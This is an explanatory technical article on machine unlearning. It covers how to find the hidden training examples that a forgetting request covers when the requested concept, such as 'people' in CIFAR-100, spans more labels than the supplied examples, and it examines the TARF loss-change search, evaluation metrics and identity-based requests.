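# Finding the training data that a forgetting request targets when the concept does not match the labels

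## What a forgetting request asks for, and what has to be found

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been there. The original motive was privacy. European data-protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a company that trained a model on someone's data may have to remove that data from the model. Researchers have since applied the same idea to biased or inappropriate material. Most of their work is about how to adjust the model, but someone first has to decide which training examples a forgetting request covers.

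Suppose a company has trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. A requester wants the model to forget "people" and supplies the training images labelled "boy" and "girl". The request also covers the images labelled "baby", "man" and "woman", which the requester did not supply. An engineer who removes only the supplied images leaves three of the five relevant classes in the training data.

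The example recurs throughout *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2024), a June 2024 preprint that introduced this kind of mismatch as a research setting. A revised version with different numbers (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2026. Zhu, Han and colleagues criticize earlier work for treating the class label and the target concept as the same. The target concept is what the requester wants removed from the model, whether or not a label names it.

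Once the two come apart, several sets of images need separate names. The counts below are for the "people" request.

| Term | Meaning | Classes | Training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Given examples | Images supplied with the request or already marked for forgetting | boy, girl | 1,000 |
| Target set | All training images that realise the target concept | baby, boy, girl, man, woman | 2,500 |
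| Hidden examples | Members of the target set that are not among the given examples | baby, man, woman | 1,500 |
| Remaining data | Training data minus the given examples | the other 98 classes | 49,000 |
| Retain set | Training data minus the whole target set | the 95 classes outside "people" | 47,500 |

The remaining data is easy to confuse with the retain set, but it also contains the 1,500 hidden examples. The task is to find these among the 49,000 remaining examples, of which they make up about 3 percent. In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues call them "false retaining data", a fitting name because a careless split would keep them.

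The problem resembles positive-unlabelled learning, a comparison Zhu and colleagues draw in the preprint. In positive-unlabelled learning, one trains a yes-or-no classifier from a few confirmed members of a category and a large set of unsorted examples. Unlearning goes on to use the sorted data to change a model, so sorting mistakes affect the changed model.

### The retrained reference

The cleanest way to honour a request is exact unlearning, which means discarding the model and training a new one from scratch on the retain set. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes this as effective but often impractical, because every new request requires another full training run. Even on CIFAR-100, a tiny dataset by current standards, retraining took about nine times as long as the fine-tuning method described below and about 700 times as long as gradient ascent, according to the run times in the 2024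 preprint. This has led to interest in approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights with less computation.

Unlearned models are judged against a retrained model, even where nobody would retrain in practice. Zhu and colleagues define this reference as the model whose weights minimise the average loss, the usual measure of prediction error, over the retain set. Their goal is for the unlearned model to differ from the reference as little as possible on average over the whole training set. It therefore has to match the reference both on the images it was supposed to forget and on those it was supposed to keep.

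A forgetting request should not require the model to get every forgotten image wrong, because a model that never trained on those images might still get many of them right. *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that when a request covers only part of a class, a well-aligned method should lower accuracy on the hard images and leave the easy ones alone, since a model retrained without them would recognise the easy ones anyway. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 broad categories, one of them "people", without any images of boys or girls. The classifier had learned "people" from babies, men and women, and it still put 88.22 percent of the boys and girls in that category, so forcing that figure to zero would damage the model for no reason.

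The usual formulation leaves out the search problem because it assumes that somebody already has the complete forget set. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026), for instance, divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set, and defines the retain set as everything outside the forget set. The assumption holds in the two standard kinds of experiment, since researchers either draw a random subset to forget themselves or choose a class and use the labels to identify its examples. According to the 2024 preprint, most earlier work makes this assumption. The preprint mentions one exception, a method that starts from a few examples and uses a generative model to approximate the rest.

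The assumption fails for "people", which also makes the evaluation unreliable. If the engineer treats "boy" and "girl" as the whole forget set, the reference model is trained on the remaining 49,000 images and learns to recognise babies, men and women. An unlearned model that closely imitates this reference will pass every comparison with it and still recognise people, so the evaluation won't reveal the mistake.

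*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes the word "untraining" for undoing the effect of a fixed set of examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent. The requester in the running example wants unlearning. The engineer would have done what was asked if the request had been only to remove those particular files.

### Why CIFAR-100

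Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-100 from a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's page for the data, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 100 classes of 600 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images, so there are 50,000 training images in all. They also grouped the 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, so every image has a fine label, such as "boy", and a coarse one, such as "people".

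The second label makes the data useful here. A researcher can give the search method only the fine labels, ask it to find "people", and keep the coarse labels back as the answer key. The key identifies all 1,500 hidden examples, so the researcher can score the search image by image. It also identifies the true retain set, so the researcher can retrain a model on that set as a correct reference, which an engineer facing a real request would not have.

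Because the labels have two levels, Zhu and colleagues could train one classifier on the 100 classes and another on the 20 superclasses. They mostly used ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size. They kept "boy" and "girl" as the given examples and varied the model and the target concept, which produces the conventional case and three kinds of mismatch. The "people" request with the 100-class model is the kind they call target mismatch.

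They ran the same tests on CIFAR-10, and the comparison shows how much the grouping matters. This companion collection has as many images but only ten classes and no official superclasses, so the researchers paired the classes by hand. They paired automobile with truck, which is reasonable, but they also paired deer with frog and horse with ship. Their "vehicle" request covers automobiles and trucks but not airplanes or ships, so a search method that returned ships would score lower.

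The CIFAR-100 groups are better, though they still reflect one person's choices. Krizhevsky concedes on the page that mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables. Each image also has only one coarse label, so a photograph of a bicycle counts as a vehicle even if someone is riding it. In the test, "people" means only five classes, but a real requester might well mean the cyclist too.

The commands published with the code for *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2026) specify forgetting 4,500 of the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class, which suggests that the researchers set aside a tenth of the data. The preprint's figure of 88.22 percent is consistent with this, since it matches 794 images out of 900 but no whole number out of 1,000. If so, the requester in the experiments hands over 900 images and 1,350 stay hidden. The round numbers have the same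 proportions and are easier to follow.

### Two simple methods and four measures

Two basic unlearning methods serve as points of comparison throughout this literature, and both take the split of the data as an input.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the given examples rather than lower it, so the model gets worse at those images. It is very fast because it uses only those examples. However, in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) warn that maximising the loss can make the optimisation unstable and harm the model's performance on new data.

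Fine-tuning instead leaves out the given examples and continues ordinary training on the rest of the data for a few rounds. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what training no longer reinforces.

Hidden examples undermine each method differently. Gradient ascent on boys and girls affects babies, men and women only as far as the damage spreads to them. Fine-tuning on the remaining data is less suited to the request because that data includes the 1,500 hidden examples with their correct labels, so the model gets extra training on what the requester wants it to forget.

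To judge the outcome, Zhu and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference on four measures:

- accuracy on the target set, which they call unlearning accuracy (UA);
- accuracy on the retain set (RA);
- accuracy on test images (TA), to check that the model still works on new data;
- membership inference (MIA), an attack that tries to tell from the model's confidence whether an image was in its training data. A higher figure means that the attack classifies more of the target set as never trained on.

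The first of these covers the whole target set, including the hidden examples. A method that completely erased "boy" and "girl" but left the other three classes untouched would therefore have an accuracy of nearly 60 percent, compared with zero for the 100-class reference.

The Gap is the average of the four distances from the reference:

Gap = ( |UA − UA_ref| + |RA − RA_ref| + |TA − TA_ref| + |MIA − MIA_ref| ) / 4

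In the conventional task from the 2024 preprint, the 100-class model has to forget only "boy" and "girl". The retrained reference scores 0.00 on the target set, 97.85 on the retain set, 76.03 on test images and 100.00 on membership inference. The fine-tuned model scores 0.67, 96.32, 72.34 and 100.00 on the same measures. The two models therefore differ by 0.67, 1.53, 3.69 and 0 percentage points. The average of these differences is the Gap, which is 1.47 points here, and a smaller Gap is better.

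Because Gap averages four differences from the reference, it can hide a large failure on one of them. A model that missed the reference by 40 points on the target set and matched it on the other three would have a Gap of 10, the same as a model that was 10 points off on all four. Those are very different results for a forgetting request, so target-set accuracy is worth checking separately.

All four measures also depend only on the model's outputs. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025), researchers had a ResNet-50 network unlearn 100 random classes of ImageNet-1K, a much larger image collection. The unlearned models came close to the retrained one in classification accuracy, but a comparison of the networks' internal representations showed that the forgetting was less complete than the accuracies suggested. A small Gap is therefore stronger evidence that the outputs are right than that the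 information is gone.

### Scoring the search

The Gap depends on both how well the search found the target set and how well the method then removed it. Identification precision and identification recall measure the search alone. Precision is the share of the selected examples that belong to the target set, and recall is the share of the examples to be found that the search selected.

Suppose a search through the 49,000 remaining images selects 1,600. Of these, 1,200 are babies, men or women, and the other 400 are chimpanzees and other mistakes. Precision is 1,200 out of 1,600, or 75 percent. Recall is 1,200 out of the 1,500 hidden examples, or 80 percent. The 300 missed images stay in the data the model continues to learn from, and the 400 wrong ones are removed from it although nobody asked for that.

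Neither precision nor recall is much use alone. Selecting all 49,000 images gives perfect recall but a precision of 3 percent. Plain accuracy is even less useful, because a search that selects nothing classifies 47,500 of the 49,000 images correctly, or 97 percent.

Recall and precision also depend on whether the given examples are counted. Counting the 1,000 given images of boys and girls as both targets and found images would raise recall in this example from 80 to 88 percent and precision from 75 to about 85 percent, even though the search found no additional images. The fair count excludes them because the requester had already found them.

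## Working out how the requested concept relates to the labels

Whoever handles a forgetting request should first ask whether it covers only the supplied files or everything of their kind. The correct outcome depends on the answer, which can't be determined from the files alone.

### These examples, or everything like them

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* defines each reading by the model that a perfect method would produce. In these definitions, D is the training data, S is the set of given examples and A is the training procedure. Perfect untraining produces a model that matches A(D \ S), a model trained from scratch on everything except S. Perfect unlearning produces a model that matches A(D \ S_full), where S_full is the target set, meaning all the training examples that capture the concept.

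Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the images, so the same data produces slightly different weights each time. "Matching" therefore means that two distributions of models are close. An established definition of untraining sets two tolerances, ε and δ, and requires for every set R of possible weights that

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[untrained model is in R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. With both tolerances at zero, the distributions are identical. The paper leaves open how best to measure closeness for unlearning.

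Correct untraining changes nothing when the model did not memorise the given examples, meaning it would have predicted their labels just as well without training on them. Correct unlearning could still require a large change, because the model learned the concept from many other examples. The classifier with 20 broad categories comes close to this, since it recognised most boys and girls as people without training on any.

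A method built for untraining may therefore fail at unlearning. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* cites experiments on corrupted training data in which such methods failed catastrophically when given only some of the corrupted examples. The usual tests can miss this failure. If a membership inference attack fails on the boys and girls, that is evidence of untraining, but the same attack might still succeed on the men and women.

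Unlearning and untraining are the same task when S already contains the whole target set. This is the practical reason to search for hidden examples. If an engineer finds all 1,500 of them and adds them to S, the unlearning problem becomes an untraining problem, which most existing methods are designed to solve.

The paper also answers two objections to its vocabulary. The first is that the field already separates "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". The paper replies that both work by feeding particular examples to an algorithm, and that nobody has settled whether the names describe the algorithm's input or its output. The second objection is that each paper could simply state its own setting. The paper replies that shared terms make methods easier to compare. For an engineer with one request to process, the second objection seems mostly right, because the important step is writing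 down which images the reference model may train on.

The paper's treatment of privacy is more debatable. It classes users' requests to delete their data as untraining, and the removal of dangerous knowledge or an artistic style as unlearning. But Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, point out that European and Californian law define personal information by its link to an identifiable individual. The wording of a request is a better guide than its motive. "Delete these five photographs" is a request for untraining, but "Delete everything you have about me" also covers photographs that the requester has never seen, so somebody has to look for them.

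### What "boy" and "girl" leave open

Even if the requester wants everything of the same kind as the given examples, the examples don't determine what kind that is. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* notes in a brief remark on its definition that when S is only part of S_full, it does not uniquely specify the concept. For example, images of boys and girls fit at least four concepts in CIFAR-100.

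| Possible concept | Classes it covers | Hidden examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boys and girls | 2 | 0 |
| Children | 3 (adds baby) | 500 |
| People | 5 (adds baby, man, woman) | 1,500 |
| Mammals | 30 | 14,000 |

A wrong guess about what the requester meant can cause large errors even if the search works exactly as intended. If the requester meant "children" and the engineer removes "people", the search finds all 500 babies but also removes 1,000 men and women, for a precision of 33 percent. If the requester meant "people" and the engineer removes only "children", precision is 100 percent but recall is 33 percent.

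A better similarity measure can't fix this. It might rank babies closest to the given examples, then women and men, then chimpanzees, but where to stop depends on what the requester meant. For the target-mismatch task in the preprint, Zhu and colleagues assume that the engineer knows how many of the remaining classes belong to the concept. If the engineer knows that the number is three, the concept can't be "children", which would add only one class. Few real requesters would think to provide such a count.

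The easier remedy is to ask the requester, ideally for the name of the concept. Without a name, the engineer can show the requester a few borderline images and ask whether each one counts. One photograph of a man is enough to tell whether the requester means "children" or "people", and one of a chimpanzee is enough to tell whether they mean "people" or "mammals".

For some forgetting requests, there is no particular subset of the training data to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* limits its definition to concepts for which removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference, and mentions edge detection as an ability outside that definition. An image model could learn to detect edges from almost any photograph.

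### Three label domains and four cases

Once the concept has a name, the engineer can compare it with the labels. Zhu and colleagues do this with three label domains, which are the sets of categories used to express the given examples (L_D), the model's output (L_M) and the target concept (L_T). They write L_D ≺ L_T when the given examples use narrower categories than the concept, and L_D = L_T when the two are equally broad.

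With "boy" and "girl" as the given examples, the two CIFAR-100 models and two possible target concepts make four combinations.

| Target concept | Model with 100 classes | Model with 20 superclasses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boys and girls | All matched: L_D = L_M = L_T | Model mismatch: L_D = L_T ≺ L_M |
| People | Target mismatch: L_D = L_M ≺ L_T | Data mismatch: L_D ≺ L_M = L_T |

Hidden examples exist only when the concept is "people". When it is "boys and girls", the requester has supplied every example, and the difficulty in model mismatch is to separate boys and girls from the other people who share their label. Zhu and colleagues divide their method in the same way in their ICLR 2026 slides. The first phase, which looks for hidden examples, addresses target and data mismatch. The second phase, which separates the concept from what the model should retain, addresses model mismatch.

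The two tasks in each column of the table use the same model and the same given images, and differ only in what the requester intends. So an engineer can't tell "all matched" from "target mismatch", or "model mismatch" from "data mismatch", by inspecting the data.

The preprint's results for the 20-superclass model show that the success of unlearning depends heavily on what the requester intended. Gradient ascent on the boys and girls lowered accuracy to 6.78 percent on them and 6.00 percent on all people. This is close to ideal if the requester meant "people", because the reference model retrained without people scores zero on them, and the Gap is only 2.43 points. If the requester meant only boys and girls, however, it is a bad failure. The reference model retrained without them still classifies 88.22 percent of them as people, and the Gap is 39.68 points. The accuracies that Zhu and colleagues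 report for the two tasks are consistent with a single unlearned model scored against two references.

### When the concept already has a label

In a data mismatch, the target images are easy to find if the requester names the concept. A model with 20 superclasses learned from images labelled with those superclasses, and "people" is one of them. The engineer can look up that label and get all 2,500 images, including the 1,500 hidden ones, without computing any similarity. The result is complete apart from labelling errors.

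The search is hard only when the request consists of examples without a name. Even then, the engineer will notice that every supplied image is labelled "people", so "people" is an obvious guess. The requester may still have meant "children", or just boys and girls, and none of the 20 labels matches either group. The remaining problem is again mostly that the examples fit more than one concept, and asking the requester would solve it faster than an algorithm would.

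This makes data mismatch a less convincing reason to build a search method than target mismatch, where no label for "people" exists and somebody has to choose among 98 other classes. The same doubt applies to a demonstration in the preprint with Stable Diffusion, a system that generates images from text. Zhu and colleagues used a limited set of supplied images and a pool of unsorted ones to make the system forget how to generate a tench, a kind of fish. The concept's name was already in the prompt, "a photo of a tench". The experiment is a fair test of a search without labels, but an engineer with a labelled collection would have started by looking up that word.

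Target mismatch is also much easier to resolve when the requested concept has a name. Someone who knows that the requester means "people" can pick out "baby", "man" and "woman" from the class names. This shortcut is worth comparing properly with search by similarity.

### Larger tables of cases

The four cases come from a larger table. If the given examples, the model and the concept can each use either class labels or superclass labels, there are eight combinations. Zhu and colleagues list all eight in the preprint's appendix. The first four hold the given examples at the class level and are the cases above. The other four start from a whole superclass:

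- If the model and the concept also use superclasses, everything matches.
- If the concept is a superclass and the model has fine classes, the task resembles all matched. The requester has handed over all 2,500 images of people, and the engineer has to erase five outputs instead of one.
- If the concept is a single class, the given examples go beyond it. This happens with either type of model, and Zhu and colleagues call both combinations impractical.

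They then add a third level, below the class, such as a few of the boys, which gives 27 combinations. Twelve repeat the cases above at a different level, nine are "impractical" and six are new. The given examples, the model and the concept are all at different levels in three of the new combinations.

The most realistic of these begins with a handful of photographs of boys, a model with 20 superclass labels and a request to forget "boys". The model's "people" label covers 2,500 examples, of which only 500 are boys, and the given photographs include only a few of those. The engineer has to find the other boys inside the "people" label and separate them from everyone else there. This request combines the difficulties of model mismatch and data mismatch, so neither term describes it.

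The preprint includes experiments on all six, although they only approximate the third level. Zhu and colleagues changed how many whole classes they supplied or how many the concept covered, rather than supplying part of a class. In two of the tasks, they enlarged the concept to seven similar classes. Those two tasks and the "people" task show how fine-tuning responds to an incomplete request.

| Classes supplied | Share of the target set hidden | Accuracy on the target set after fine-tuning |
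| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 7 | 57% | 53.11% |
| 2 of 5 ("people") | 60% | 58.18% |
| 2 of 7 | 71% | 67.52% |

Accuracy stays just below the hidden share each time. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning removed the supplied classes and left the hidden ones almost untouched. The Gaps reported for the seven-class tasks are less reliable because their reference scores match those for "people" to two decimals, although a model retrained without seven classes should differ from one retrained without five. Zhu and colleagues may have reused the five-class reference.

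### When the given examples go beyond the concept

All four cases assume that the given examples fall within the concept, or L_D ≼ L_T in the notation above. The definition in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* has the same restriction, since S must lie inside S_full. This restriction excludes nine of the 27 combinations, as well as ordinary mistakes such as a photograph of a doll among the supplied images of girls.

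Zhu and colleagues defend the assumption by saying they expect users or internal examiners to identify only a limited amount of the data, which makes too few examples the more likely problem. That is plausible for someone who comes across unwanted images one at a time. The assumption also keeps the research problem manageable, because the given examples can then serve as reliable samples of the concept. If some of them were wrong, a search for similar images would also return images that resemble the wrong examples.

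However, people often submit material in larger units than the thing they object to. Someone who wants their face removed may send an entire family album, and a company may report a whole folder because some of its files are confidential. The problem is harder to avoid with text, because even a single offending document is mostly ordinary language. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, addresses private and copyrighted content that language models memorise, and its title implies that not every supplied word should be treated as a target.

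An over-broad request causes a different kind of damage because it includes images that belong in the retain set. Suppose the requester supplies images of boys and girls but wants only boys forgotten. Gradient ascent would push the model to get the 500 images of girls wrong, and fine-tuning on the remaining data would leave them out. Searching the remaining images can't fix this because the mistakes are among the supplied images.

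Calling the assumption "impractical" therefore seems too strong. It is a reasonable simplification for an experiment, but an engineer should check it before starting. If the request names the concept and supplies a thousand images, someone can look through them and return any that don't belong. Without a name, there is nothing to check the images against, which is another reason to ask for one.

### When the concept cuts across the labels

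The label-domain comparison also assumes that categories nest, as the category "boys" does within "people". Requests about individual people often break this assumption. In a collection of faces labelled by age, one person's photographs may fall into several age groups, and each group contains many other people. The concept "this person" is then not broader than, narrower than, or equal to any label.

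*Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (Choi and Na, 2023) introduces two collections of this type. MUFAC has more than 13,000 face images from South Korea, sorted into eight age classes, the youngest covering birth to age six. MUCAC has 30,000 celebrity faces with three yes-or-no labels: male or female, old or young, and smiling or not. Both also record an identity number for each person. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the forgetting requests concern identities, while the model predicts the age group or facial attribute. It also notes that MUFAC comes from family albums and shows the same people at quite different ages.

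Removing a label makes no sense here. Deleting the youngest age class to forget one person would remove the photographs of every small child in the collection and miss that person's photographs as an adult. Choi and Na observe that with a yes-or-no label, removing a class would also destroy the task, because the classifier would have only one possible answer.

The identity numbers are a second set of labels that the model never predicts, and looking up the right number returns exactly the target set. Many collections have similar records, such as account names, file paths or upload dates, so it makes sense for an engineer to look for them before trying to infer identity from the images.

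Even a complete target set does not guarantee forgetting. Choi and Na gave each method all the images of the people to be forgotten. They then trained an attacker to distinguish those images from images of people the model had never seen, a test on which guessing would score 50 percent. On MUFAC the attacker was right about 71 percent of the time both before and after fine-tuning, compared with about 54 percent for a retrained model. Fine-tuning had almost no effect here, although it had come close to retraining when the request was for whole CIFAR-100 classes. One likely reason is that the model still has to predict ages, so further training does little to remove what it learned from these faces.

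The problem is harder when the company no longer has the training images to search. *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image* defines this task, in which the requester supplies one portrait. Fan and colleagues prepare for a limited version of it by averaging the model's internal features over each person's images while the data is still available, and storing one average per identity. When a request arrives, they delete that identity's entry, then adjust the model using the portrait and the data they are keeping. They caution that deleting the entry does not remove everything about the person from the model's weights.

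Information about a person can also cut across files. Sun and colleagues created 60 fictional people, each with 24 images and associated text, trained vision-language models to answer direct questions about them, and then had the models unlearn five of them. In one model, an unlearning method reduced correct answers to direct questions about those five from 98.57 to 44.76 percent, but correct answers to questions that identified them indirectly, through relationships and other clues, rose from 71.11 to 75.56 percent. The forget set already contained all the direct questions about these people, so this was mainly a failure of the unlearning method. The result still matters for interpreting a request, because some of the clues concerned relationships with people who stayed in the data. If a sister's record names her brother, a request to forget the brother covers only part of her record, and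 a label that applies to the whole file can't mark that part.

The table below assumes that the engineer has already removed any supplied examples that fall outside the concept.

| What the requester wants | Where to find the target set |
| --- | --- |
| Only the supplied files | The given examples are the target set; no search is needed |
| Everything similar, with no name for the concept | Ask for a name, or for a yes or no on borderline examples, before searching |
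| A named concept that matches a training label | Look up the label |
| A named concept that covers several labels | Choose the labels that belong to it |
| A named concept narrower than a label | Use the given examples if they are complete; otherwise search within the label |
| A named concept that cuts across labels | Look for another record, such as an identity number; otherwise search all the remaining data |

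## Finding hidden examples by how their loss moves

If neither a name nor a separate record identifies the hidden examples, the engineer has to infer them from the images or the model. Zhu and colleagues use the model. They start unlearning the given examples, check which other examples the model gets worse at, and treat the most affected ones as hidden. This search is the first phase of their unlearning method, TARF (TARget-aware Forgetting).

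### The search step by step

For the "people" request, the engineer has the images of boys and girls and a model with 100 classes. The class-wise version of the search has five steps:

1. Run the training images through the model and record its accuracy on each class.
2. Apply gradient ascent to the boys and girls for a short time, without training on anything else.
3. Measure the accuracy on each class again.
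4. Rank the other 98 classes by how much their accuracy changed.
5. Select the three classes at the top. If the search has worked, these are "baby", "man" and "woman".

The image-wise version, TARF-I, ranks the 49,000 remaining images individually. It uses the loss on each image instead of the accuracy on each class, and computes

score(x, y) = | ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − ℓ(f_θt(x), y) |

Here x is an image, y is its label, ℓ is the loss, f is the model, and θ and θt are the model's weights before and after the short ascent. Zhu and colleagues call this quantity "representation gravity", but "loss-change score" is a plainer name.

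Loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If the model's probability for the correct label falls from 99 to 60 percent, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change. However, a class's accuracy averages over hundreds of images, so a few odd photographs have little effect on the ranking. But the class-wise version can only select whole classes, so it could never find "people wearing hats".

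In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues use the class-wise version for their main classification experiments and the image-wise version for the Stable Diffusion demonstration. The classification results therefore test whether the method can pick the right three classes out of 98. Doing so by chance is very unlikely, since there are 152,096 possible choices, but it is much easier than picking 1,500 images out of 49,000.

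### Why similar images change together

An image's gradient has one number for each weight in the model, which gives the rate at which the image's loss would change if that weight increased. Write g_F for the average gradient of the given examples and g_x for the gradient of some other image x. A step of gradient ascent changes the weights from θ to θ + η g_F, where η is the step size. To first order, the loss on x then changes by

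η × (g_x · g_F)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The error shrinks with η², so the approximation is good for small steps.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the given examples have the gradient (1, 0), and the step size is 0.1.

| Image | Gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
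| Given example | (1, 0) | 1.0 | +0.10 |
| Remaining image A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | +0.08 |
| Remaining image B | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | +0.01 |

Image B has a slightly longer gradient than image A, but its loss changes only an eighth as much because it depends mostly on a weight that the step does not change. The search would therefore rank A first.

Computing these inner products directly for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, would require a separate gradient for each of the 49,000 remaining images. Measuring the losses before and after the ascent estimates all the inner products with only two forward passes per image. The estimate is rough because the ascent takes many steps and the gradients change along the way.

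### Different labels can reverse the effect

In target mismatch, the given and hidden examples have different labels, which can make the hidden ones harder to find. Suppose the model gives an image of a girl a probability of 0.7 for "girl" and 0.3 for "woman", and gives an image of a woman 0.2 for "girl" and 0.8 for "woman". In the model's last layer, the gradient is the image's features multiplied by the errors in these probabilities. For the classes "girl" and "woman", the errors are (−0.3, +0.3) on the first image and (+0.2, −0.2) on the second, so their inner product is −0.12.

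Considering only the last layer, gradient ascent on the girl therefore lowers the loss on the woman if the two images have similar features. This happens because the ascent makes "girl" a less likely answer, and "girl" was the main wrong answer for the woman. If both images had the label "people", the errors would have the same signs and the loss on the woman would rise.

The earlier layers can have the opposite effect. They compute the features that all images share, so damaging a feature that helps recognise girls probably also makes women harder to recognise. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger.

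The preprint's results for plain gradient ascent suggest that the damage to shared features usually has the larger effect. After five passes through the data (epochs), the 100-class model correctly classified 1.33 percent of the boys and girls and 21.38 percent of all people. Its accuracy on babies, men and women was therefore about 35 percent, compared with 96.64 percent on the 95 classes outside "people". In the model with 20 superclasses, where the labels match, the same calculation gives an accuracy of only about 5 percent on the hidden examples.

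With an average of 96.64 percent, up to four of the other classes could still have fallen as far as the hidden ones, so these figures don't prove that the ranking is right. TARF's own result is better evidence, because its final model recognised only 0.29 percent of the people in the training data. That would hardly be possible if it had kept training on babies, men or women.

### A bound based on feature distance

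In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues connect the change in loss to the distance between images in the model's feature space. Let F be the given examples and G another group, with average losses L_F and L_G. After one ascent step on F, from θ to θ′, their bound is

L_F(θ′) − L_G(θ′) ≤ L_F(θ) − L_G(θ) + η λ C d ‖∇L_F(θ)‖ + O(η²)

Here, d is the average distance between the features of the two groups, and ‖∇L_F(θ)‖ is the length of the gradient on F. The factor λ measures how strongly the features respond to changes in the weights. Zhu and colleagues define it as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of those responses. The constant C comes from their main assumption, that the loss varies smoothly with the features.

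If the two groups have similar features and similar starting losses, a small step can't push the loss on F far above the loss on G, and the search relies on this.

However, the bound implies only that nearby groups change together. Distant groups may also change together, because a larger distance only loosens the limit. A class with quite different features could therefore still lose a lot of accuracy and be selected by mistake.

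The smoothness assumption is also most natural when both groups have the same label. Two images with identical features but different labels have different losses, and the last-layer calculation above shows that one loss can rise while the other falls. The bound is therefore more convincing for data mismatch than for target mismatch, although the engineer needs the search most for target mismatch.

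The preprint gives no such bound, but it describes one way the search can fail. Zhu and colleagues propose that if a hidden example lies further from the centre of the given examples than any of them does, its loss will change by a noticeably different amount. The search is then likely to miss the hidden examples that look least like the given ones, which are also the hardest for a person to guess.

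### Choosing the threshold

TARF turns the scores into a selection with a threshold β and a gate τ, which is either 0 or 1 for each remaining example:

- τ = 0 if the score is above β, or if the time t is earlier than a switching time t₁;
- τ = 1 if the score is below β and t is at least t₁.

A gate of 0 excludes the example from training, and a gate of 1 includes it. Before t₁, every gate is 0 because the search is still running.

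Zhu and colleagues set β using the ranking and prior information about the request. For target mismatch, that information includes the number of hidden classes. If there are three, β goes between the third and fourth classes in the ranking. The image-wise version would similarly require the number of hidden images, which is 1,500, or their share of the remaining data.

The table shows what happens to the "people" request if the ranking is perfect but the engineer has the wrong number.

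| Classes selected | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 3 (correct) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 30% | 100% |

The ICLR version also assumes that the engineer knows the number. A published test of the method therefore measures how good the ranking is, and provides little evidence about whether an engineer would know where to stop.

One alternative is to look for a large gap in the scores. If three classes lose 50 points of accuracy and the fourth loses five, the cut-off is obvious. But the theory doesn't guarantee a gap, and a concept with both typical and unusual members may not produce one.

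The engineer could also withhold some of the given examples and see how they score. Withholding random images would be misleading, because a withheld image of a boy has the same label as the boys used in the ascent, so its loss will probably change more than a baby's. Withholding a whole class would be fairer, for example by running the ascent on boys alone and checking where girls rank. With two supplied classes, however, that gives only two measurements.

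The most practical option is probably for the engineer to use the ranking to choose which borderline images to show the requester, taking one photograph from each of the ten most changed classes. The engineer then needs neither β nor the number of hidden classes, and the requester still has to check only ten classes instead of 98.

### What TARF does with the selection

After the search, TARF minimises the sum of two terms:

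k(t) × (−average loss on the given examples) + (1/N) × Σ τ(x) × loss on x

The first term continues the gradient ascent, with a strength k(t) that declines over time. The second term is ordinary training on the N remaining examples, except those the gate removes because they were selected. Both terms are active in the second phase, and only the ordinary training continues in the third.

The selected examples are therefore only left out of training. Zhu and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on them. The model forgot roughly the same amount either way, but leaving the examples out hurt accuracy on the retain set less. Examples that the search missed have a gate of 1 and stay in training.

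It isn't clear whether TARF can correct a mistaken selection. The formula fixes the scores at t₁, but the preprint's pseudocode recomputes the ranking in every later epoch. Recomputing might make an early mistake permanent. If the search wrongly selects "chimpanzee", the model stops training on chimpanzees and may get worse at them, which would keep the class near the top of the ranking.

The preprint is also inconsistent about when the phases change. According to its main text, training on the remaining data begins at t₁ and the ascent ends at t₀. For target and data mismatch, one appendix gives t₁ = 2 and t₀ = 1, but another gives t₁ = 1 and t₀ = 2. Only the second pair allows a phase in which both terms are active.

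The ascent probably runs for one epoch before the second measurement, and this duration is important for the search. The two appendices give different values of t₁, but both mean one epoch if one appendix counts epochs from one and the other from zero. The pseudocode also gives one epoch if t₀ is 2, although it uses t₀ where the text uses t₁.

The preprint is less clear about when the ascent stops. It defines the ascent's strength as k(t) = k × (T − t − t₀)/T, where T is the total number of epochs. With T = 10 and t₀ = 2, the strength reaches zero at epoch 8, although the text implies that the ascent ends at epoch 2. After epoch 8 the strength becomes negative, which would train the model on the given examples again. In the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues fix this by preventing the strength from falling below zero.

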